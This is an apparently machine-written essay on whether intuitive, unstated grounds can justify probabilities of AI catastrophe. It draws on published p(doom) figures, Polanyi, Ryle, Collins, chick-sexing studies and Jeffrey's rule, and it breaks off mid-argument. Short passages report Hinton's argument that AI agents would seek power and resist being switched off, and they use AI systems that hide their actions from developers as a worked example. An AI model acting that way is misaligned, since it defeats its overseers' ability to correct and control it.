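# Whether tacit and unarticulable grounds can justify a probability of AI catastrophe

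## What a probability of AI catastrophe is, and what it means for its grounds to be unstated

A p(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers, executives and commentators give figures ranging from under 1% to above 99% in interviews and on social media. Some of them say their figure rests partly on intuition. Others say they understand the danger in a way they cannot fully put into words. Critics reply that a number without reasons behind it deserves no weight. The dispute is about whether grounds that a person cannot or does not state can justify a probability, for that person and for anyone who hears it.

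A probability estimate, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects an event. It doesn't have to come from counting past cases. A lawyer can give a client a 70% chance of winning even though there are no identical trials to tally. The same estimate can be written as odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 95% is 19 to 1. Odds show differences near the ends of the scale more clearly than percentages do. The change from 99% to 99.99% looks small, but it raises the odds from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1.

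### The published figures

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits the post with suddenly making the term "P(doom)" mainstream. Many other estimates lack the clear event and deadline that Hubinger gave. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The table adds figures from Scribner's explainer and from a critical essay by Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

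| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | about September 2036 | Harford |
| AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 | Harford |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, alignment theorist | over 95% | human extinction | none given | Shendruk |
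| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined | none given | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | no number; far less likely than nuclear holocaust | "doom", not further defined | none given | Scribner |

Yampolskiy's odds are about 90,000 times the lowest odds compatible with Hubinger's post. No one can tell from the numbers alone how much of that gap is disagreement and how much comes from different events and time spans. Hubinger and the AI forecasters clearly do disagree. Killing everyone includes killing a billion people, so Hubinger's figure commits him to a probability of more than 10% for the forecasters' event by 2036, at least double what they give it by 2050.

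Estimates vary widely even when everyone answers the same question. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including specialists in AI and other fields and practiced forecasters, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Shendruk reports that answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and that the highest median of any group was 4.75%.

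Some people avoid giving numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. That phrase avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether Christiano agrees with Hubinger or with the AI forecasters.

### Why no track record can settle them

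The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone gives a 10% probability to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, that person is well calibrated at 10%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock centered his forecasting work on this kind of check, and Harford summarizes the method as making a measurable forecast, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

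Checking these forecasts against what happens fails whether or not the catastrophe comes. If it comes, nobody will be left to score them. If Hubinger's decade passes without one, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who said 1% will have given it 99%. That favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1, which would hardly change anyone's mind. A long period without catastrophe would count heavily against a figure as high as Yampolskiy's, but his has no date attached. The past doesn't help either, because anyone alive to check would find that AI has never wiped out humanity, however dangerous the technology is.

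Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that no established field has a track record of predicting an AI catastrophe, so stating a percentage implies an expertise nobody has. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", in contrast to probabilities for weather and plane crashes, which are based on physics or a century of accident data.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, by Tetlock and others, tries to get around the difficulty by having AI systems forecast harms of increasing severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe whether the smaller harms occur, so they can score those forecasts. How far accuracy on the smaller harms is evidence of accuracy on the largest depends on how similar small and large AI disasters are. If the worst case involves systems that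 outwit everyone at once, a good record of forecasting thousand-death accidents may be little evidence of skill at forecasting it.

The critics are right that there is no record to check a p(doom) against, but that doesn't mean it has no grounds. The lawyer's 70% also concerns a trial that will happen only once, and it may rest on extensive knowledge of judges and evidence. The client, though, can ask how the lawyer's other cases turned out. Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, so a well-founded figure and a worthless one can look the same to an outsider.

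### Figures that their holders call gut feelings

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe humanity out, "but that's just gut" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). As a partial reason, he said that people are still the ones building these systems, that they are ingenious, and that with enough research they might find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them. This explains why his figure isn't 90%, but not why it is 10 to 20% rather than 40%.

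A month later an interviewer suggested to Hinton that his estimate was about 20% within twenty years. "More or less, yes," he answered, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), adding that all such numbers were gut feelings and that there was no really good way to estimate any of them. In the same session he argued that capable AI agents will tend to seek power and try to avoid being switched off, because they need to set themselves subgoals, and power and staying on help with almost any goal. Hinton therefore has stated reasons for thinking the danger real, but he relies on his gut to get from "real" to a particular percentage. The only range he has offered as common ground among experts came in a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, where he said the chance of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%.

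Hinton was still saying this in August 2026, when he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, he called 10% a not unreasonable figure while insisting that nobody knows how to produce a sensible one. According to *“AI教父”辛顿*, a report of that interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he thought 1% would be silly. He also said the catastrophe might now come in perhaps ten years or less, having earlier put it at thirty to fifty years and then at ten to twenty. His percentage has hardly changed as this timeline has shortened. That makes sense if he means the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, since an earlier date need not change that chance, but if he means the chance within a fixed period, the percentage should have risen.

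Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% as "not grounded on science". *‘We're creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If Huang's objection holds, it applies to low estimates too. LeCun thinks doom is very unlikely, but he also says that any guess is a wild one, and like Hinton he has no past catastrophes to count.

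Yudkowsky has been far more confident than Hinton and, in at least one exchange, more reluctant to give a number. In 2021 he had a long written discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about how advanced AI was likely to turn out. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's abstract arguments applied to the real world as cleanly as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky had said that the last hope was some favorable surprise nobody had foreseen, which he called a miracle. Ngo asked how probable he thought it was that a miracle would save us. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't find numbers especially helpful there, and that if he had one he would probably not publish it. Ngo then asked him to say just whether it was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky answered "Less" within a minute or so.

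He added that much of the pessimism came from how unprepared people seemed to take advantage of a miracle, and less from the rarity of miracles. This is more useful than his answer of "less than 10%", which fits situations that call for quite different plans. For example, a 40% chance of a miracle and a 20% chance of exploiting it give 8%, and so do a 10% chance of a miracle and an 80% chance of exploiting it.

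### Four reasons why grounds go unstated

The grounds of a judgment are whatever it actually rests on, whether or not the person making it can say what that is. Reasoning is legible when every step from grounds to conclusion is written down and another person can check each one. Grounds can fail to meet this standard for several reasons, and the 2021 conversation contains an example of each.

Sometimes grounds are unstated because nobody has written them down yet. Nate Soares, who later wrote a book on AI extinction with Yudkowsky, said he had a sense that Yudkowsky might be wrong about how far one of his central arguments applied. Soares described the case for this as "not-quite-articulated-to-my-satisfaction" and offered to try putting it into words. Grounds like these can be stated with time and effort. The example also shows that unstated grounds can count against pessimism, since Soares's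 were reasons to doubt a pessimistic argument.

People also withhold grounds on purpose. Yudkowsky told Ngo that anyone who really knew what kind of breakthrough might lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, should "shut up about it" and tell only a few carefully selected people, presumably because publishing it would bring the danger closer. Such knowledge could be put into words, and a trusted reviewer could check it in private, but everyone else would have to take its existence on faith.

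Other grounds could be conveyed, but only with great effort. Ngo asked about the concept of utility, the weight an agent gives to possible outcomes when it chooses among them. Yudkowsky answered that to grasp the concept as he held it, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He still sketched one, which was to take an agent whose choices seem to break the rules of expected utility, work out a series of trades that would drain its money, and repeat this a few dozen times. That is less work than a university course involves. Much of advanced mathematics takes years of practice to understand, and people don't conclude from this that its grounds can't be put into words.

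The remaining possibility is that the grounds cannot be stated at all. Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that much of his knowledge came from experience working with deep generalizations, which extend to cases where their relevance isn't obvious, and that trying to convey "the real source of the knowledge feels doomed". The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit knowledge its name, held that people always know more than they can tell. The knowledge Yudkowsky described is the best candidate in the exchange for knowledge of that kind, but he reported only how trying to convey it felt, and a teacher who hadn't found the right exercise would feel the same.

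Hinton's percentage doesn't fit any of these cases well. He says that he is guessing, and he doesn't claim to have a hidden argument or trained judgment that others lack. Yudkowsky, by contrast, claims to know something that he has trouble conveying. People call both "intuition", but defending one would do little to justify the other.

### Whose justification?

Justification is what makes holding a belief or a probability reasonable rather than arbitrary. Whether Hinton is justified in his 10 to 20% depends on what he has seen in fifty years of work on neural networks and how well he has weighed it. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens justification a defeater. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and dig.watch records that he has since admitted to being wrong by about a factor of three. That is a mild defeater for his sense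 of AI timing. It is one forecast about hospitals, where he thinks he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is, and it is only loosely relevant to whether machines smarter than people would seek power.

Someone who hears a probability has different evidence from the person who states it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he agreed that year to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He knew that many very intelligent people were more alarmed than he was. He couldn't examine their thinking directly, so he set about reading their arguments. A researcher with a real but inexpressible feel for the subject might be entitled to 30%, while someone in Gowers's position, who sees only the number and a crowd of experts who disagree,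 has no good reason to copy it. Shendruk's complaint that the public must "trust the source, not the method" is about the listener's position and leaves open whether the source is right.

Public bodies spend other people's money and restrict what other people do, which is one reason for them to demand stated grounds from anyone whose estimate is to guide them. But they can act on a risk without endorsing anybody's figure for it. In the interview that Constantin describes, Hinton says that you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. This assumes that whoever told you had some way of knowing, and a passenger who stays behind loses only a ride. Still, with stakes this high, the exact percentage may matter less than it seems. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over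 eight million. That holds whether the risk is 5% or 50%. But the 0.1% is also an estimate, and it has no more of a track record behind it than Hinton's figure.

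## Kinds of tacit knowledge, and which could bear on an event that has never happened

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Yudkowsky seemed to claim some when he told Ngo that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge felt doomed. In the usual examples from philosophy, people balance on bicycles, recognize faces and tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. They do these things thousands of times and generally find out when they get one wrong. Nobody has had any practice with AI catastrophes, so it isn't obvious that anyone could have tacit knowledge of how likely one is.

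### Polanyi on clues and wholes

Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in two books, *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives a shorter account. A person can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say which features they recognized it by. Polanyi's explanation is that they have focal awareness of the face, which they attend to, and subsidiary awareness of its features, which they rely on without attending to them. He calls this attending *from* the clues *to* the whole. Some clues, such as tension in the eye muscles, never reach consciousness. Others can be noticed, but focusing on them disrupts the performance. For example, a pianist can freeze if he concentrates on his fingers.

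If Polanyi is right, a competent judge will often be unable to list the grounds for a judgment. An incompetent judge may be unable to list any because there are none, so the inability is not evidence of whether grounds exist.

Polanyi also uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side by an angle *a* while riding at speed *v* has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to *v*²/*a*. Nobody learns to ride by memorizing this formula, but someone who has never been on a bicycle can use it to check an explanation of why cyclists stay upright. Someone who hears a p(doom) is in a similar position, because they want to know whether the forecaster has a real skill and don't need to acquire it themselves. The fact that riders can't learn from the formula is therefore weaker support for relying on a forecaster's tacit knowledge than it may seem.

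Polanyi draws support from an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables came up, but they couldn't say which syllables led to shocks. They could learn the connection only because the shocks kept following the same syllables.

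Polanyi thought that scientific discovery works in the same way. A scientist starts an inquiry with only a vague intimation of what there is to find, and gets from there to a theory by steps that nobody can specify. This part of his account comes nearest to AI catastrophe, because a future discovery has no past instances either. But he claims little for such intuition, calling it a workaday skill for guessing "with a chance of guessing right", and he doesn't say how large the chance is. His example is Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, and he gives no examples of scientists whose intimations came to nothing.

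He also held that calling a tacit process critical or uncritical makes no more sense than calling a high jump either one. But according to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he thought critical judgment does apply when a person asserts something in articulate form. A published p(doom) is an assertion of that kind, even if all the grounds for it are tacit.

### Knowing how and knowing that

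Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He thought no amount of factual knowledge could turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. One of his arguments is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs in several versions. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If acting intelligently always required first considering a truth about how to act, considering that truth intelligently would require first considering another, and nobody would ever get started. A common reply is that people can use what they know without considering it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, knowing that this opens it, without thinking about that fact.

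In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that you could swim that way. Their argument relied partly on grammar. Knowing where to find an Italian newspaper means knowing the answer to a question, and "knows how to" has the same form in English. Critics have pointed out that Russian has a separate verb for know-how that never takes a question or a that-clause. The more obvious objection is that someone can know a truth of the right form without being able to swim. A non-swimmer learns such a truth when an instructor points at someone in the pool and says "you could swim like that", but still can't swim. Defenders of the view usually answer that a swimmer grasps the truth in a special, practical way, an idea the critics find obscure. *On Amnesia and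 Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) adds the case of Henry M., a patient with amnesia who could acquire and keep new skills but not new knowledge of facts.

A p(doom) is a judgment about what will happen, so a skill at judging could support it, but an ability like balance could not. Both sides of the debate about know-how allow for skills at judging. Ryle counted drawing inferences as something people know how to do. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson 2017) defines skill at an activity as a disposition to form the knowledge that guides it. One of its examples is a scientist who knows, through her skill at assessing theories, that one theory is better than another. She doesn't need a general rule, just as a good basketball player can know that this defender will fall for a feint now even though no formula picks out all such moments.

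The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected to views like Stanley and Williamson's that experts cope with situations no rule covers. Stanley and Williamson answer that one skill yields different knowledge in different situations, so experts should be able to handle new ones. This helps the defender of tacit grounds, because it means trained judgment can be knowledge of facts and can extend to cases the judge has never met. But nobody can know something false, so a person who tends to form confident false beliefs about AI has no skill on this definition, however practiced those judgments feel, and the definition gives that person no way of finding out. The situations Stanley and Williamson discuss are also only mildly new, such as a surgeon who has operated on many patients running into a surprising complication, or an outfielder having to catch an unusually hit ball.

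### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the term covers three different things, which usually occur together: relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words, at least a bit at a time, but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping secrets or because it hasn't occurred to them that someone else needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collins thinks that this too could be made explicit in principle, and Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is a step towards doing so.

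Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a society and sharing its standards. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what people in that society accept. He says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might one day explain it.

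Collins took decades to separate the three kinds. In his first paper, published in 1974, he described how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and said the process was more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. He later concluded that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. Until someone spells it out, he says, relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds, because people can only get it by spending time with those who have it. This weakens any argument that relies on how hard something feels to convey, including Yudkowsky's.

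### The chick sexers

Chick sexing is the stock example of a skill that experts can't explain. Hatcheries that supply egg producers need to remove the males early, but the comb that marks a rooster doesn't appear until a month after hatching. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide, and that they look at the chick's rear end and see that it is male or female.

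Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were seeing. They first asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in a set of photographs. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump bulged outward in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then wrote a single sheet of illustrated instructions that took about a minute to read. In it they explained where to look and described male bumps as round like a ball or a watermelon, and female ones as pointed or flat.

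They tested the sheet on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks. Everyone sorted 18 photographs, nine of each sex, and then sorted them again in a different order. About half read the sheet in between. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for 24 years on average, judged the same photographs.

| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score if each type came up as often as in real flocks |
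|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The 16 novices who took the test twice without reading the sheet scored 59% and then 54%, so practice doesn't explain the gain. The instructed novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 after it. This similarity is better evidence than the scores alone that the sheet described something the professionals were using, since novices relying on an unrelated trick would probably have made mistakes on different pictures.

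Reading the sheet didn't make anyone a chick sexer. The photographs came from a collection made to show rare and difficult types, and the professionals, who are over 98% accurate at work, had never learned from pictures. With a live chick they can press on the bump and watch it change shape, but they also need the skill to handle the bird. They said they had reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but had needed over three years on average to reach their best, mostly because of rare types in which the bump isn't apparent. They could also describe more of what they did than the legend suggests. They said they looked for the "bead", and some described males as round and females as pointy.

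Polanyi had written that what students learn when they practice identifying rocks, plants and diseases can't be conveyed by words or even pictures. Yet one page of words and pictures taught novices a good part of how to sex chicks. Polanyi could rightly reply that the novices still had to see a bump as round, which no sheet explains how to do. But nearly everybody can see that something is round, so nearly everybody could check the sexers' grounds.

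An interviewer might draw out a rule that an alignment theorist had been using without noticing, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson. Testing the rule would be much harder. Chick sexers can settle a disagreement by cutting the chick open. In the 1960s one hatchery paid them one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than about 97% of the time would have lost money. Psychologists generally want regular feedback of this sort before they trust an expert's intuition. No one has a set of civilizations that built advanced AI and are known to have survived or died out, so an interviewer could put the theorist's grounds into words without learning whether they were any good.

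### What experience could carry over

Estimating p(doom) doesn't require balance or dexterity, so somatic knowledge is irrelevant. The kind of recognition chick sexers have doesn't help either. Carlson could recognize a male chick because he had seen millions of them, but nobody has seen a world on its way to being wiped out by AI.

Relational knowledge could matter a great deal. An engineer at an AI company who has seen unpublished test results knows something relevant to the risk, even though no catastrophe has happened. But the engineer could write it down, if only for a trusted reviewer. Such knowledge is therefore a reason to ask people for their grounds, but it doesn't support the claim that the grounds can't be stated.

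The remaining kinds are collective knowledge and skill at judging. People who work in a field for years learn which results their colleagues trust, and what a company does when a safety test could delay a launch. Outsiders can learn some of this by talking to practitioners, and Collins calls what they gain interactional expertise. Much of this knowledge is hard to state. It comes from events that have happened many times, and it might bear on AI catastrophe in several ways.

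One kind of tacit knowledge is a sense for which theories generalize. Someone who has watched many theories being applied beyond the cases that inspired them might get a feel for which will hold, and Yudkowsky claims to have this sense in his remarks about deep generalizations. Scientists often extend theories and find out whether they hold, so there are many past cases to learn from. How much a person learns from them depends on whether they predicted the results in advance and whether they remember the failures. Studying natural selection after it has succeeded is very different training from predicting whether theories still in doubt will hold.

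People who have run engineering projects know that first versions break, often in ways nobody expected. This gives them some reason to expect unforeseen faults in a first attempt to control a new kind of AI system, but they can't tell from it whether such faults would kill everyone. Nearly all the failures engineers have lived through could be repaired, so the same experience could just as well train them to feel that people find and fix problems in time. Which of these feelings applies to AI depends on whether there would be a second try. People can debate that with explicit arguments, and experience building bridges or databases doesn't settle it.

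Experience with institutions may be the most useful kind of tacit knowledge. Governments and companies constantly respond to warnings, accidents and rivals, and an official may have watched them do it for thirty years. Yudkowsky was pessimistic partly because he doubted that people were prepared to make use of a favorable surprise. A career regulator might well have a better-trained sense of how institutions would respond than an alignment theorist. Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is limited evidence for this, since decades of work on neural networks had not taught him how hospitals behave.

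### No past instances, so no tacit knowledge?

A critic can object that tacit knowledge needs past instances, and that because there has never been an AI catastrophe, nobody has tacit knowledge about one.

The argument works only if "past instances" means the same thing in both premises, and on either reading one premise is false or in doubt. If it means instances of the very event in question, there are none, but tacit knowledge doesn't need them. Stanley and Williamson's surgeon can deal with a complication she has never met before. If it means instances of something similar enough to learn from, the claim that tacit knowledge needs them is well supported, since Lazarus and McCleary's subjects needed the shocks and Carlson needed the birds. But such instances may exist, because there have been many extended theories, failed projects and slow regulators.

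The critic could insist that none of these is similar enough, because a system that outwits everyone at once would be unlike anything people have dealt with. That is a reasonable position, and many of the most worried people hold it too. But the more someone stresses that advanced AI would break with all precedent, the less they can rely on a feel for theories, projects or institutions that they acquired before it existed. Someone who expects AI to behave much like earlier technologies can draw on more experience, but most of that experience is of disasters that people survived.

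Forecasters must judge whether old experience transfers to AI, and that judgment may be as immediate as recognizing a face. No one has been able to test whether their sense of what resembles an AI catastrophe is reliable. But people can usually explain this judgment. A forecaster who feels that AI development is like rocketry can say in what respects, and others can look for differences. We can therefore more reasonably expect an engineer to explain why rockets are a good guide to AI than to explain why a design looks wrong.

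The critic is right about the catastrophe as a whole. Trained judgment can support only parts of a p(doom), and the estimate can depend mostly on the other parts. Suppose a former regulator's experience justifies a 60% probability that governments would fail to stop a dangerous AI system in time. Even if such a system is certain to exist, she also needs the probability that the failure would be permanent, and her experience can't tell her that because people recovered from every failure in her career. If that probability could be anything from 1% to 90%, her p(doom) could be anything from 0.6% to 54%.

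## How evidence that cannot be put into a sentence can change a probability

Experience may support part of a p(doom) even when it can't support the whole. But a forecaster who has learned something she can't describe still has to work out how much it should change her probability. Bayesian updating, the standard method, doesn't help her because it starts from a statement she now knows to be true.

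Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease. The test for it comes back positive for 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't. After a positive result, the doctor's new probability should be her old probability of disease *given* a positive result, which is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Philosophers call this conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits it into two stages. First, the probability of the evidence statement, "the test was positive", goes to 1 without any inference, since the doctor just reads the result. Then she infers the probability of the disease from that result.

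### Jeffrey's objection

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought people often have no suitable statement for the first stage. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he imagined someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but it might be blue or, less probably, violet. Looking at the cloth changes the probability the person gives each color, but the person isn't certain of any color and can't say exactly how the cloth looked.

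Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), borrowed another example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare that you know was read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally likely. When you hear the voice, your probability for Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused the change, but you can't describe them, and you wouldn't recognize the correct description if you read it. Jeffrey says this doesn't make you irrational, and that you still have good reason to be pretty sure it was Gielgud.

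A defender of conditioning can answer that you are at least certain that you had the experience you just had. But to condition on that, you would need to have had, before hearing the voice, a probability that the speaker was Gielgud given exactly that sound. Nobody has such probabilities for sounds they can't describe. You could condition on a vaguer statement, such as "the voice struck me as Gielgud's", and ask how often voices have struck you that way when the speaker was someone else. This is sensible, but it treats a faint resemblance and an unmistakable one alike. Jeffrey's complaint was that the statements people become certain of leave too much out.

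*Radical Probabilism*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, lists the assumptions that lead to conditioning. One is that people assign probability 1 to their observations. Jeffrey rejected this assumption but still required a person's probabilities at any one time to be consistent with each other.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's alternative takes the direct effect of an experience as given and works out what follows from it. Let B be the statement whose probability the experience changed, and let A be any other statement. Then:

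new P(A) = P(A|B) × new P(B) + P(A|not B) × new P(not B)

Here P(A|B) means the probability of A given that B is true.

Suppose an engineer spends several weeks working with a new AI system. B is the statement that systems of this kind will learn to hide what they are doing from their developers. She thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.4 if B is true and 0.05 if it isn't. At the start she gives B a probability of 0.3, so her p(doom) is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.155. At the end she finds that she gives B 0.7, although she can't say what in the system's behavior changed her mind. Her p(doom) is now 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.295.

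An experience she can't describe has nearly doubled her p(doom), although she learned from it only about how the system behaves. The 0.4 and the 0.05 express how she connects hiding to catastrophe, and it is fair to ask her to explain them. They also limit how far her impression can move her p(doom), which would be 40% if she became certain that such systems will hide things and 5% if she ruled it out. Her impression of B alone therefore couldn't raise it to Yudkowsky's 95%.

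The rule gives the right answer only if the experience leaves P(A|B) and P(A|not B) unchanged, a condition that Jeffrey calls rigidity. It seems to hold for the recording. The voice is evidence about who is reading, but not about whether either man loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Olivier is much more likely than Gielgud to have loved her, so your probability that the reader loved her goes down, but only because you now think the reader is probably Gielgud.

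The engineer has to be more careful, because the same weeks may also have given her the sense that these systems are clumsy at hiding things. Suppose her original 0.3 for B consisted of 0.1 for skilled hiding, with a 0.8 chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 for clumsy hiding, with a 0.2 chance. These average to the 0.4 she started with. If her experience raised only the probability of clumsy hiding, from 0.2 to 0.6, her new p(doom) is 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.015 = 0.215, where the terms are for skilled hiding, clumsy hiding and no hiding. Dividing the cases only into "hides" and "doesn't hide" would have overstated it by 8 percentage points.

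### Bayes factors and the pathologist

The engineer's 0.7 reflects both what she learned in those weeks and what she believed beforehand. A colleague who started out more skeptical could have had the same experience without ending up at 0.7. She can isolate what she learned by dividing her new odds by her old odds, which gives the Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Her odds on B rose from 3:7 to 7:3, so the factor is 49/9, or about 5.4. A colleague who gave B a probability of only 0.1 and learned just as much should multiply his odds of 1:9 by 5.4, which raises his probability to about 0.38. If he shares her estimates of the probability of catastrophe, 0.4 if B is true and 0.05 if it is false, his p(doom) rises from 8.5% to about 18%.

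In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that an experience multiplies your odds by some number instead of setting a final probability. One benefit is that the order of experiences no longer matters. Under Jeffrey's original rule, if one look at the cloth sets your probability for green at 0.7 and another sets it at 0.4, you end up with whichever came last. If each look multiplies your odds instead, you get the same result in either order.

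*Probabilizing Pathology* (Jeffrey and Hendrickson, 1988/89) applies this idea to medicine. A pathologist who examines a tissue slide may be unable to spell out what it shows, but she can still report how far it moved her odds. Suppose she thought cancer was 20% likely before looking and 60% likely afterwards. Her odds rose from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. The patient's own doctor already puts cancer at 40%, or 2:3, after a physical examination. Multiplying his odds by 6 gives 4:1, or 80%. If he adopted her 60% instead, he would lose what he learned from the examination. But the multiplication works only if his evidence and hers don't overlap. If his notes influenced how she read the slide, multiplying by 6 counts the notes twice.

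A hospital can test the pathologist's factors without understanding how she arrives at them, because surgery or years of follow-up show which patients had cancer. If her factors are right, she will report a 6 six times as often for patients who had cancer as for those who didn't. So people can check evidence even when nobody can describe it. The engineer's company might be able to test her sense that a system hides things in a similar way, if it later finds out which of its systems did. But if she reported a factor for catastrophe itself, the company would have no outcomes to compare it with.

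### Was the shift warranted?

Jeffrey's rule gives the consequences of the engineer's change from 0.3 to 0.7, but it can't show that she should have made it. If she had moved to 0.7 because she was sleeping badly, the same arithmetic would give her a p(doom) of 29.5%.

Jeffrey acknowledges that applying his rule correctly requires only that the old probabilities be consistent with one another and that the new ones be consistent with one another. He adds that when the number of possibilities is finite, nearly any change fits the formula if you divide them finely enough. Doing that, he says, "is simply to start over from scratch". A forecaster therefore can't defend a p(doom) by saying that she followed Jeffrey's rule.

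His defenders can reply that conditioning has the same gap, since the doctor's calculation doesn't show that she read the right patient's result. That is true, but a colleague can look at the result and catch the mistake, while the engineer's colleagues can see only her 0.7.

Jeffrey seems to have thought it was a mistake to demand a further basis for the judgment. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* summarizes his view as holding that probabilistic judgment is "basic and irreducible" and that nobody starts learning from an ideal, unbiased position. Critics have asked how someone who thinks probabilities are subjective can also think some are better than others. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argues in *Radical Probabilism Revisited* that the two views are consistent. You can call the pathologist's 60% a personal judgment, for example, and still prefer it to a first-year student's.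 But the reasons to prefer it are her training and record, which the formula doesn't include.

The rule also makes it easy to mishandle defeaters. If you look at the cloth, move from 0.3 to 0.7 for green, and then learn that the candle was inside a green glass, you should move most of the way back to 0.3. But if you applied the rule only to green and not green, and assumed that the color of the glass was unrelated to the color of the cloth, the rule will keep them unrelated, and learning about the glass will leave you at 0.7. To avoid this, you have to consider the cloth and the glass together from the start and judge how the look affects the probability of each combination. Someone who suspects that her unease about AI comes from films about robots would have to do the same, and she can only do it for sources of error that she has thought of.

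### Counting the same impression repeatedly

The philosopher Daniel Garber raised a different objection to Field's version in 1980. If an experience always multiplies the odds by the same factor, repeating it would multiply them again. Someone could then become nearly certain that a cloth is green by glancing at it repeatedly in the same bad light.

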